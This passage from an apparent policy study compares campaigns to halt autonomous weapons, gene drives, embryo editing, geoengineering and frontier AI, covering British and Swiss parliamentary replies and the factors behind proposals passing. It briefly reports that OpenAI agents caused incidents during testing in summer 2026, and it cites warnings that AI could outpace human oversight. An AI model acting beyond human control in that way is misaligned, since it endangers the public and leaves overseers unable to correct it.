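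A committee report has a practical advantage over a ten-minute rule bill because the government is expected to reply to each recommendation within two months. It can let a backbencher's bill run out of time without giving reasons. The government first responded to the human rights committee by praising the AI Security Institute as the best-resourced body of its kind in the world. The institute tests models, but companies give it access voluntarily.

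The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on 18 November. It wanted a regulator able to pause or ban models. Its 11 members, seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat, examined how Britain could keep frontier AI safe without losing the economic benefits. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the law, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no "power to stop".

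| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | Superintelligence, largely autonomous AI research and training meant to improve dangerous skills | Parliament in advance, with the Home Secretary and the courts applying the law |
| Human rights committee | Emotion inference, and perhaps the release of models that do badly in evaluation | Parliament for emotion inference, a regulator for the rest |
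| Business committee | Any model the regulator finds too dangerous | A regulator, case by case |

The business committee's proposal could reach more systems than the ban, since a regulator could halt an ordinary model already on sale. But nothing would stop until the regulator acted, so the regulator would need good evidence early. The committee partly addressed this by including controls on training and on the use of models inside companies among the gaps it identified. Unlike the government's approach, these controls would cover the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. A minister could accept all of the committee's proposals without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

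### The prime minister's guardrails

Burnham answered in person on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and question the prime minister. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute added that it was highly uncertain. Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems might build their successors without human control.

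In January a minister had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable. By November the prime minister was worried about the same automated research that Sobel's bill would make a crime, but he proposed a different remedy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 to agree:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
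- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The only bill he promised to pass was one on cyber security that the government already had under way.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, supports this on incident reporting and independent checks, but less so on the committee's "power to stop". Burnham said people must be able to intervene, but did not say who would have the legal authority to make a company stop. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's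 evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

The campaign's influence on this change is hard to judge. Burnham attributed his speech to the institute, other leaders and his talks with the laboratories, and did not mention the bill or the letter. He had also seen a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month. The 70 signatories got the forum they had asked for, since AI will be at the top of the G20's agenda. But they had wanted "a coalition of the willing", which could begin without the most reluctant governments. The G20 works by consensus, so the compact can contain only what both the United States and China accept.

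## How governments reply and how proposals are rewritten

Governments in the other cases often answered much as British ministers did on AI. They gave a reason for not halting the technology, and then they or other participants proposed milder wording.

### Six reasons for refusing

Governments gave some of these reasons in formal replies to parliaments and others in treaty talks or speeches.

| Reason | Technologies | What the governments did later |
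|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | Autonomous weapons, gene drives, heritable genome editing, AI | Kept their position and at most clarified the rules |
| It is too early | Autonomous weapons, solar geoengineering, AI | Sometimes accepted the concern, but not a halt |
| Only international action will work | Autonomous weapons, AI | Joined or started international talks |
| Research or innovation would suffer | Autonomous weapons, gene drives, AI | Backed non-binding or case-by-case rules |
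| Rivals would gain | AI | Opposed compulsory limits |
| The definition is unworkable | Autonomous weapons, AI | Wrote or kept a definition that suited them |

Governments can nearly always say that existing law is enough, because some law applies to almost any activity. This reply is strongest when the law requires permission in advance. Nobody in the EU may release a gene drive organism without a permit, so the Commission could reasonably argue that a moratorium would add little. Humanitarian law requires states to review new weapons, but each state reviews its own. Britain's AI regulators mostly act when somebody uses a system, which is too late to stop a company from building a dangerous one.

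Britain gave the "too early" reply on autonomous weapons in December 2016. Earl Howe, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that such weapons did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, if ever, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions* (2017). Campaigners wanted a ban then because the weapons did not yet exist. Scientists and governments also said it was too early to use heritable editing, but they used this as an argument for holding off on the technique.

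In May 2024, Austria's defence minister replied that autonomous weapons needed rules in European law and that a human must always make the final decision (Austrian Parliament). A Green member then asked what she was doing at national level. The EU's AI Act, however, does not cover military systems, as the Social Democrat Katharina Kucharowits complained in Petra Bayr's *Stoppen wir den Einsatz von Killerrobotern*. A separate Austrian motion argued that a national ban could set an example for other countries (Austrian Parliament).

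Governments almost never argue that a moratorium would help their rivals, except when the subject is AI. Armies presumably had the same worry about autonomous weapons, but it is awkward to say so at a disarmament conference. Russia instead cited defence interests, and the United States cited the protection of civilians.

Whether a complaint about definitions is fair also depends on the technology. It is easy to say what counts as releasing a mosquito or transferring an edited embryo to a womb. The complaint is fair for superintelligence, which is harder to define because nobody has built it. It is weaker for autonomous weapons. The Swiss government acknowledged in 2022 that the lack of an international definition was partly political, and it then wrote a working definition.

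### When the reason no longer applied

One way to test a government's reason is to see whether its position changes once the reason no longer applies. The claim that a proposal comes too early is the easiest to test. In 2019 the United States would not accept a study of geoengineering before the next IPCC report. The IPCC finished that report in 2023, and in 2024 American diplomats accepted a scientific study in principle but opposed any mention of a halt. Britain was still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, although armies had reportedly used a few drones that chose their own targets. Britain moved furthest on AI, from doubting superintelligence in January to warning of "a dangerous tipping point" in November, but the prime minister still did not propose a ban.

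In these cases, the reason for delay poorly predicted what happened when the delay ended. The reply "existing law is enough" was a better predictor, since Britain used it to oppose new rules on autonomous weapons in both 2013 and 2026. But that reply sets no end date, so a government never has to reconsider it.

Governments that called for international action usually pursued it. Austria took autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly and co-sponsored the 2026 proposal for a protocol, and Britain put AI on the G20's agenda. But the CCW and the G20 both work by consensus, so a government can keep its promise to act internationally without ever having to accept a halt. The evidence for all six reasons is thin because there are few cases and governments often gave several reasons at once.

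### Switzerland's motions and postulates

In Switzerland, the government's reply and the rewriting of proposals are both formal steps. Members of parliament can submit a motion, which obliges the Federal Council, the country's government, to act if both chambers adopt it. They can also submit a postulate, which needs the approval of only one chamber and asks the government to examine a question and report on it. The Federal Council publishes an opinion on each motion or postulate, recommending that parliament accept or reject it. An interpellation requires only an answer from the government. Martina Munz, a Social Democrat, used one to ask about gene drives, according to gentechfrei.ch's *Factsheet GeneDrives* (2020).

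The chambers can change the wording of a motion or postulate before adopting it, so the government may receive a different instruction from the one its author wrote. The Swiss Federal Council (2020) agreed to print the submitted wording beside each request to close a file, so that members could see the original aim. It reports every year on the motions and postulates that parliament has sent it, most recently in *Motionen und Postulate der eidgenössischen Räte im Jahr 2025* (2026).

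The record is longest for autonomous weapons. In March 2017 two members of the National Council, the lower house of Switzerland's parliament, submitted motions calling for an international ban, and members of six parties supported them. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary Motion 17.3214* (2017) translates the one by Chantal Galladé, a Social Democrat. Under it, the Federal Council would be "mandated to work, at the international level, for a prohibition of autonomous weapons". Galladé excluded armed drones flown by a human pilot and machines that can navigate but not fire on their own. She argued that software could never distinguish civilians from combatants with certainty, and that it would never be possible to say who was responsible for a war crime.

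*Fachkommission für Frieden und Sicherheit / Einladung* (2017), a notice from Galladé's party, SP Schweiz, quotes the Federal Council's opinion. The government welcomed the aim of preventing fully autonomous weapons from being used in breach of basic principles of international law, and said it had pushed early for expert talks at the CCW. The party called this position ambivalent.

The opinion had in effect already rewritten the motion. Galladé wanted to ban the weapons themselves, whereas the government endorsed preventing uses that are already illegal. The two aims differ only if engineers build a weapon that can reliably be used lawfully, and the foreign ministry had expressed doubts that this was possible. Galladé would still ban such a weapon, while the government would allow it.

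In January 2021 the National Council's security committee submitted a postulate, *Clear Rules on Autonomous Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. It was separate from Galladé's motion and much less demanding. The committee asked the government to assess how an "operational doctrine" for future autonomous weapons could be formulated in line with international ethical standards, and how Switzerland could promote such standards abroad. A doctrine sets out how an army will use a weapon, so the request implied that Switzerland might have such weapons.

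The Federal Council agreed to the postulate within a month, the National Council adopted it on 10 June, and on 2 February 2022 the government declared it fulfilled (FDFA, the foreign ministry). The government replied in an annex to the FDFA's *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy 2022–25*. There it defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without direct human supervision or control, and partially autonomous weapons as those that do so under such control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons if they are unpredictable, if nobody can limit their effects as the law requires, or if they cannot otherwise be used lawfully.

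Switzerland gave up little by rejecting these weapons, since the strategy says the army has "no need for or interest in" them. The government also remained free to use partially autonomous systems, such as defences against incoming missiles. But the Federal Council did support regulating autonomous weapons, for example through a new CCW protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless welcomed the 2026 Geneva mandate, which did not guarantee a protocol.

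The Swiss government's main reply on AI was to wait. In May 2023 Raphaël Mahaim, a Green, submitted a motion for legislation to regulate the public use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) without halting AI development. The Federal Council recommended rejecting it because its own analysis of AI regulation was still under way and it saw no gaps in existing law, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. In February 2025 the government ordered a draft law, due by the end of 2026, to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention (datenrecht.ch). The National Council rejected Mahaim's motion that May; by then the government was citing the planned draft. A 2025 interpellation included the question of why Switzerland should wait that long (datenrecht.ch).

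Members treated a motion on copyright and AI training data differently and set aside its original wording. National Council member Katja Christ said the submitted text would in practice have banned AI, with serious consequences for research, and that no other country had gone so far. Swico (2025), which represents the digital industry, quotes her with approval, so its account gives only one side. Speakers acknowledged the concerns of copyright holders but wanted to avoid a rule that only Switzerland had. The motion therefore met two of the usual objections to a halt, harm to research and the disadvantage of acting alone.

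The Swiss parliament had less reason to debate heritable editing because the constitution already forbids altering the genes of human embryos and reproductive cells. The government asked for an international study of solar geoengineering, but its proposals failed in Nairobi in 2019 and 2024.

### Seven ways to rewrite a halt

| Move | Before | After | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the halt with conditions | Gene drives, 2018 draft: "refrain from" release | "only consider" release under three conditions | A halt for each project until it met the conditions |
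| Turn a duty into a study | Swiss motion, 2017: "work… for a prohibition" | Swiss postulate, 2021: assess an "operational doctrine" | Support for international rules, but no general ban |
| Narrow from development to use | Belgian motion, 2017: national ban on "development, production and use" of autonomous weapons | Belgian resolution, 2018: keep them out of the armed forces | The limit on Belgium's own army |
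| Add exemptions | US House bill, 2025: no enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Senate compromise: five years, with some child-safety and likeness laws exempt | Most of the freeze on state laws |
| Leave legal force for later | CCW chair's plan, October 2026: a "draft protocol" | Adopted mandate: "an instrument" | The talks, but no commitment to binding rules |
| Offer a rival text | IUCN Motion 133: no releases until members vote again | IUCN Motion 087: case-by-case assessment | Scrutiny and consent, but no halt |
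| Give a regulator the power to halt | Sobel's bill: prohibit "development, deployment and operation" | Business committee: a regulator with the "power to stop" | Potentially all of it, if the regulator acts |

Conditions for release and a regulator's power to stop projects both replace a general halt with case-by-case decisions, but they place the burden of proof differently. Strict conditions hold a project back until its developer meets them, while a power to stop lets it go ahead until the regulator has enough evidence to intervene. Conditions therefore keep more of a moratorium's effect when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, though a regulator can make up some of the difference if it gets information from inside companies early. Switzerland is moving from a moratorium on genetically modified crops towards case-by-case approval for plants from newer breeding techniques, according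 to *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025), a report from the federal environment office (BAFU).

Narrowing a proposed moratorium from research to deployment weakens it little if the danger begins with deployment. A gene drive mosquito in a secure laboratory threatens nobody outside it, so campaigners gave up little when the European Parliament asked only for a halt on releases. The same change would weaken a moratorium on frontier AI far more, because OpenAI's agents caused the incidents of summer 2026 during testing. Belgium's change falls between these cases. Its 2018 resolution would keep autonomous weapons from Belgian soldiers, but without a national ban a Belgian company could still develop them for export.

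Postponing the decision on whether rules will be legally binding keeps binding rules possible, but the CCW's consensus rule still lets reluctant governments block them at the end of the talks. Supporters may accept this if the text specifies what it would prohibit, but the Geneva mandate does not.

Softer wording can make a proposal look more changed than it is. Austria's National Council voted in February 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control, a member recalled in a 2024 speech (Austrian Parliament, 2024). In April 2024, a five-party motion based on an earlier one by Kucharowits asked instead for "international regulation" (Austrian Parliament, *Internationale Regeln für KI-gestützte Waffensysteme*, 2024). The member who recalled the 2021 vote still wanted a comprehensive ban on weapons that escape effective human control. "Regulation" can include such a ban, and the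 broader word may have helped the parties agree on one text. Members were still asking for more in June 2026, when one of them submitted another motion on fully autonomous weapons (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

Exemptions usually leave most of a moratorium in place, but they win support only if they answer the objection of someone whose vote matters. The US Senate compromise on freezing state AI laws included exemptions, but these did not provide the federal rules that critics of the freeze wanted most. Wyoming's exemption for cloud seeding did not win over the state's House. In Maine, by contrast, the governor had named the one exemption she wanted.

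## What separated the proposals that passed from those that did not

The usual explanations for why a moratorium passes or fails are the voting rule, the opposition, a recent scandal, support across parties, expert opinion, a clear definition and an end date. Fifteen proposals from the eight cases allow a rough check of each explanation.

A proposal counts as adopted if the body that received it accepted a text that still contained the halt, even if the text had no legal force. "Losers" means that at least one decision-maker or lobbyist taking part expected to lose money, military advantage or a planned project because of the halt. A "shock" is a widely reported incident of the feared activity in the previous two years. Where one campaign produced several similar texts, as with the state geoengineering bans, only one or two are included.

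| Proposal | Outcome | Binding | Decision rule | Government support | Backers | Losers | Must-pass bill | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous weapons moratorium, Human Rights Council, 2013 | Not taken up | No | Majority | No | UN rapporteur | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Autonomous weapons ban, European Parliament, 2018 | Adopted | No | Majority | Split | Several parties | No | No | No |
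| 3. Autonomous weapons protocol, CCW, 2026 | Weakened | Yes | Consensus | Split | Most states present | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Halt on gene drive releases, CBD, 2018 | Weakened | No | Consensus | Split | Bolivia, others, NGOs | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Halt on gene drive releases, European Parliament, 2021 | Adopted | No | Majority | No | Several parties | No | No | No |
| 6. Engineered wild species moratorium, IUCN, 2025 | Defeated | No | Majority in two chambers | Not known | NGOs, Indigenous groups | Yes | No | No |
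| 7. Embryo-editing rider, US Congress, 2015 | Adopted | Yes | Majority | Neutral | Republicans | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Heritable editing moratorium, all states, 2019 | Not taken up | No | Each state decides | Split | Scientists, ethicists | No | No | Yes |
| 9. Geoengineering halt, CBD, 2010 | Adopted | No | Consensus | Yes | Governments | No | No | No |
| 10. Marine geoengineering amendment, London Protocol, 2013 | Adopted, not in force | Yes | Two-thirds must ratify | Yes | Governments | No | No | Yes |
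| 11. Geoengineering ban, Florida, 2025 | Adopted | Yes | Majority | Yes | Republicans, a few Democrats | No | No | No |
| 12. Geoengineering ban, Wyoming, 2026 | Refused introduction | Yes | Two-thirds to introduce | Not known | Legislative committee | No | No | No |
| 13. Data-centre halt, Maine, 2026 | Vetoed | Yes | Majority, then governor | No | State legislators | Yes | No | No |
| 14. Superintelligence ban and AI pause, US Congress, 2026 | Stalled | Yes | Majority, then president | No | Democrats, one independent | Yes | No | Yes |
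| 15. Superintelligence ban, UK Parliament, 2026 | Stalled | Yes | Majority | No | Several parties | Yes | No | Yes |

Six of the fifteen proposals passed. The next table shows how those six divide on each feature, with their row numbers in parentheses.

| Feature | Adopted with it | Adopted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Losers taking part | 0 of 7 | 6 of 8 (2, 5, 7, 9, 10, 11) |
| Government support | 3 of 3 (9, 10, 11) | 3 of 12 (2, 5, 7) |
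| Must-pass bill | 1 of 1 (7) | 5 of 14 (2, 5, 9, 10, 11) |
| Consensus rule | 1 of 3 (9) | 5 of 12 (2, 5, 7, 10, 11) |
| Shock first | 2 of 5 (7, 10) | 4 of 10 (2, 5, 9, 11) |
| Several parties, in legislatures where the split is clear | 2 of 3 (2, 5) | 2 of 3 (7, 11) |
| Binding text | 3 of 8 (7, 10, 11) | 3 of 7 (2, 5, 9) |
| End date or condition (rows 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 13 and 14) | 2 of 7 (7, 9) | 4 of 8 (2, 5, 10, 11) |

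Government support looks decisive, but this is partly circular because a consensus decision like that of 2010 requires government support. Support also faded after the London Protocol vote, and most parties never ratified the amendment. The table has only one example of a proposal that passed in a must-pass bill. As a counter-example, the Senate removed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill that Republican leaders badly wanted. The freeze is not in the table because it would have halted regulation rather than a technology.

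### Organised losers

All six proposals that passed were among the eight in which no participant stood to lose. If potential losses made no difference, this would happen in only 28 of the 5,005 possible arrangements, or about 0.6%. But eight features were checked, so a fairer upper estimate of the chance of finding such a striking pattern in at least one of them is 4.5%.

A single entry can also change the figure. Oregon Health & Science University wanted to do work that the embryo rider prevents, but it lobbied Congress only after the first rider had passed. If the university counts as a loser, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance rises from 0.6% to 3.5%, before adjusting for the number of features tested.

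The most likely reason for this pattern is that moratoria and bans pass easily when they stop very little. Of the six adopted texts, only the rider is known to have prevented work that somebody wanted to do. Florida has found no violations of its ban, the London Protocol amendment is not in force, and the CBD decision and the European Parliament's resolutions were only requests.

There are counterexamples in both directions. The proposed global moratorium on heritable editing and Wyoming's bill, which exempted cloud seeding, threatened almost no existing businesses but still failed. Landmines are the best example of the reverse. Armies considered them indispensable, but a large group of states banned them in 1997 by keeping the governments that objected from blocking the text.

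### Consensus rules and the blinding-laser ban

There is little evidence here that consensus rules make halts rarer, even though they let any party that stands to lose block a proposal. One of the three proposals under a consensus rule passed, compared with four of the nine that needed only a majority, a difference too small to mean much. The IUCN motion failed under majority rule, and most of the stalled bills would also have needed only a majority. The clearest counterexample is the CCW, whose members banned blinding lasers by consensus in October 1995.

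Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the ban on blinding lasers with the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons. Armies in about thirty countries were interested in the lasers, and some officials thought it better to blind an enemy than to kill him. Sweden and Switzerland decided in 1986 to seek a ban. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, technical and legal questions, and it persuaded governments privately instead of shaming them. Human Rights Watch presented blinding as a human rights issue. The United States at first opposed a ban but later led the support for one.

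The final wording of the ban on blinding lasers restricted armies very little. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain successfully held out for a ban only on weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide munitions, and by then few governments saw much military need for a weapon that only blinded people. The ban therefore fits the pattern that proposals pass when few parties stand to lose better than it first appears. Consensus was possible because hardly any government had a reason to veto it.

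Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent, but Rosert and Sauer think it fits autonomous weapons badly. Everybody can imagine being blinded, and a weapon built to blind is fairly easy to recognise. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a crew may use it for some tasks and not others. An autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The campaign's argument that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters may also weaken as the technology improves.

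They recommend arguing from human dignity instead, and a treaty that requires human control over weapons rather than prohibiting a category of weapon. That would remove much of the trouble over definitions. Some parties would still lose from the treaty, because one of the main reasons militaries want these weapons is that they can act faster than a person can approve each attack.

Landmine campaigners got around states that opposed a ban by moving the negotiations to a new forum. After the CCW produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada launched separate talks in which only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and two-thirds of them could adopt a text. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the treaty, which was ready for signature after 14 months. Rosert and Sauer judge that by 2020 the treaty had almost completely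 halted the use, production and trade of these mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, so a ban passed over military objections may be less secure in a crisis.

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* reports that landmine and cluster-munition campaigners each left the CCW after one failed conference, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two conference cycles over ten years. It attributes part of the delay to the pandemic. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving yet, because only 30 states supported a ban and no influential country led them. They suggested that supporters demand a majority vote inside the CCW, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. By 2026 support was much wider, but the conference still decided by consensus. A protocol passed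 by majority would bind only the states that accepted it, so its main advantage over a separate treaty would be the CCW's standing as the recognised forum.

### Shocks, party support and experts

Proposals that followed a shock passed at the same rate as the others, 40%. The birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 is the best counter-example to the idea that a scandal produces a moratorium, because nearly everyone condemned it but it led to no global halt. The births probably helped to keep the American rider in 2019, so a shock may do more to protect an existing halt than to create a new one, though a single case cannot establish that.

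AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly could not work out how far past disasters had changed people's minds and how far they had merely supplied examples to people who were already opposed. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. Opponents of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine, cite the Tuskegee syphilis study decades after it ended.

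Whether the sponsor's party controlled the timetable and was willing to use it mattered more than support from several parties. Alex Sobel had more than 70 signatories from across British politics, but his bill stalled, while Florida's ban passed with almost entirely Republican votes. The two European Parliament texts had large majorities from many parties, but they were requests, which are easier to agree on than prohibitions.

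Expert agreement was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a proposal to pass. In 2019 experts almost unanimously thought that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible, but they could not agree to call for a moratorium. Florida and Tennessee passed bans that grew largely out of the chemtrail theory. Experts disagreed about gene drives, autonomous weapons and AI, so agreement could not have produced a halt in those cases.

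Scientists may have more influence before anyone drafts a bill. AI Impacts notes that climate researchers treated solar geoengineering as almost taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence, after which papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years. On that account, scientists held back a technology for decades without seeking legislation, but one prestigious person could undo the restraint.

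### Definitions and end dates

A clear definition is not enough to win a halt. Gene drive releases and pregnancies with edited embryos are easy to define, yet proposals for global moratoria on both failed. Other halts have passed despite loose definitions. The U.S. appropriations rider on edited embryos also stopped mitochondrial replacement, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's definition of geoengineering covers both carbon removal and solar techniques.

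A vague definition does little harm if nobody expects the text to be enforced. If a text is binding and would deprive somebody of a product or a weapon, the definition determines how much they lose, so they have a strong reason to dispute it. The disputes over "autonomous" and "superintelligence" arise partly because the terms are hard to define and partly because those who would lose something can contest a definition without opposing the proposal's aim.

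Proposals with an end date or condition passed less often (two of seven) than those without one (four of eight), although end dates are meant to reassure opponents. Lander and colleagues' proposal had one of the best-designed end clauses and was not adopted, while Florida's ban passed without one. Opponents also have reason to doubt that an end date will hold, since Congress keeps renewing the embryo rider and Switzerland's parliament keeps extending its moratorium on modified crops.

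### Restraint without a moratorium

People have also held back technologies without a vote. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people did not pursue a technology they could have expected to profit from substantially, because it would harm others. Heninger's three studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The project estimates that geoengineering might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in climate damage at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet the countries with the most to gain have not tried it.

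In these cases, formal prohibitions such as Italy's ban on nuclear power were only part of the restraint. AI Impacts gives more weight to social norms, particularly where regulators could enforce them. Safety rules raised the cost of building a US nuclear plant about tenfold. They also reduced the number of plants built, which slowed the learning that had been making each new one cheaper. Regulators had little reason to take risks, because the public blames them for approvals that go badly and gives them little credit for those that go well.

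The project's main doubt about its own evidence is that it is unclear who had a strong incentive to develop these technologies. The benefits of nuclear power and faster vaccines would have gone mostly to the public, so no company could have collected most of them. If so, these technologies were easier to restrain for the same reason that halts passed where nobody who stood to lose took part in the decision. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than anyone could have captured from nuclear power or geoengineering. It also points out that AI already has a large body of research and many established careers, so a taboo among researchers would come late.

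### A test on Swiss crops

Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified crops is not among the fifteen proposals, so it can serve as a test of the patterns found in them. In March 2003, the Swiss parliament passed a law requiring permits for modified organisms but left out a moratorium that campaigners wanted. The campaigners responded that September with a popular initiative, a proposed constitutional amendment that goes to a national vote if enough citizens sign it. It would keep Swiss farming free of modified plants and animals for five years.

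The Federal Council and parliament told voters to reject the initiative. *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) summarises the government's reasons: the permit law was already precautionary, and the moratorium would restrict economic freedom and ignore the state of research. The smaller chamber opposed the initiative by 35 votes to 10. The larger one split 92 to 92, and its president cast the deciding vote against, according to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk (2005), a German group critical of genetic engineering.

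Voters accepted the initiative on 27 November 2005 by 1,125,835 votes to 896,482, with a majority in every canton, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006). It was only the fifteenth initiative to succeed since 1891. Swissvotes, a University of Bern database, lists turnout as 42.3%.

Two patterns in the table gave opposite predictions for the Swiss initiative. No binding halt there passed as a separate text without government support, which suggested that the initiative would fail. The absence of losers suggested that it would pass, and it did. Business associations campaigned against it, but economiesuisse's *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005), the Swiss business federation's response to the result, called the moratorium irrelevant in practice, because strict permit rules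 made commercial growing barely possible in the next five years anyway.

The farmers who would have grown the crops supported the moratorium. The Swiss farmers' union launched the initiative with environmental and consumer groups and the Greens, Hirter (2005) reports, and farming politicians persuaded several cantonal branches of two parties on the right and centre to defy their national leaders. Farmers already had a market for food free of modified crops and could protect it without giving anything up.

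Government opposition mattered less than the table suggests where voters could decide without the government. In the other cases, governments could usually refuse debating time, veto the text or decline to ratify it. Government support may therefore be associated with success mainly because governments control whether a proposal advances, and the association is weaker where proposals can bypass them.

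The five-year halt has now lasted more than twenty years. Parliament first extended it to November 2013, to wait for the results of the NFP 59 research programme and to prepare rules for growing modified and conventional crops side by side. According to the Swiss government, the programme ran from 2007 to 2011 and found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering in farming, but parliament extended the halt anyway. Parliament has now extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, to 31 December 2030 (Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*).

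The government gave new reasons for the halt as the old ones stopped applying. Isliker and colleagues report that after the research results came in, the government cited public scepticism and the value of farming without genetic engineering as a mark of Swiss quality. Later it wanted to study new techniques and see what the EU did, and in 2025 it wanted to give parliament time to pass a law. Isliker and colleagues argue that the halt is no longer proportionate, because the research found that modified crops are not inherently riskier than conventional ones. They add that if the halt's real purpose is now commercial, it may conflict with the constitution's protection of economic freedom.

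That is a strong argument against the safety justification. But the sponsors had also wanted to protect farming free of modified crops and give consumers transparency, and research on environmental risk could not resolve either concern. A halt meant to last until evidence is available will continue after the evidence arrives if its supporters have other reasons for wanting it.

The wording also came to resemble that of the American rider. According to the Swiss government, lawmakers replaced the direct ban on marketing modified plants and animals for farming with a ban on officials issuing permits for it. Field trials remain legal, as does the sale of approved modified food and animal feed.

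The main dispute is now over gene-edited plants, which have small, targeted changes and often no genes from other species. In 2021 the two chambers disagreed over whether the moratorium should cover them. They compromised by extending it to all modified plants and asking the government for separate rules based on risk, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*. The government's April 2025 draft law would exempt plants without foreign genes from the moratorium. The first plant of each kind would need a full risk assessment, and later ones could qualify by showing that they were comparable. Work on the law was still under way in mid-June 2026.

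The EU went further that month. Its new law treats gene-edited plants like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes by ordinary means, although their seeds must be labelled. On the day of the European Parliament's vote, the industry association scienceindustries (*New breeding methods*, 2026) demanded looser Swiss rules. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), Studer, a plant breeding professor, warned that a separate Swiss path would mean more bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange plant material.

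Breeders and researchers therefore have more to lose from the moratorium than they did in 2005. If those who stand to lose matter as much as the fifteen proposals suggest, parliament will probably exempt gene-edited plants before 2030 and keep the moratorium for plants with foreign genes, where few Swiss companies or farmers are pressing for change. Opponents of genetic engineering tried to force another vote with a new initiative in 2026, but a recount left them about 5,000 signatures short, according to Lercher's *Plötzlich fehlen 5000 Unterschriften*.

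### Few cases, linked cases and missing failures

The fifteen proposals cover only five groups of technologies, and many are connected. The CBD and the European Parliament each appear twice, and the same incident involving OpenAI's agents preceded both superintelligence bills. Those two bills were about three months old in December 2026, so it is early to call them failures. Excluding them raises the chance of the pattern on losers arising by luck from 0.6% to 1.6%.

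Comparisons within one technology are more reliable because they keep the subject constant. On both autonomous weapons and gene drives, the European Parliament adopted a halt and the UN body did not. Groups that stood to lose from a halt took part only in the UN talks, but the UN texts would also have carried more weight, so either difference could explain the results. Heritable editing and geoengineering offer no such comparison because none of their proposals in the table faced organised groups that stood to lose at the time. All three AI proposals faced such groups and failed, so there is no successful AI halt to compare them with.

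Missing failures distort the success rate even more. Six adoptions in fifteen is not a reliable guide to a new proposal's chances, because the well-documented cases include most of the successes but only a few of the bills that failed with little notice. State legislators introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in 2026, including Wyoming's, and one became law. If the 69 bills besides Wyoming's were added to the table as proposals without losers, the success rate for that group would fall from 75% to about 9%. The true figure is uncertain because some of those bills did threaten cloud seeding, but the absence of losers clearly does not make success likely, even though most successful proposals seem to have needed it.

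Some causes fail before anyone writes a proposal. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, studies why campaigns take up some causes and ignore others. Her book *"Lost" Causes* traces the autonomous weapons campaign, as she explains in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In a lecture covered by The Observer's *Researcher explores relative prominence of global policy issues* (2015), she attributed the differences in attention to how advocacy networks work and how people within them frame an issue. A few large organisations act as gatekeepers. Drawing on Carpenter's research, Rosert and Sauer note that international rule-making followed when Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross took up small arms, but no comparable process began for depleted uranium weapons, which both organisations neglected.

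Roboticists and other academics had warned about autonomous weapons for years, but the issue gained political force only after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. The group published a full report, which was a much stronger commitment than a press release, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. The report also separated fully autonomous weapons from the existing controversy over drones. But fourteen years of backing from a gatekeeper like Human Rights Watch have not produced a binding halt.

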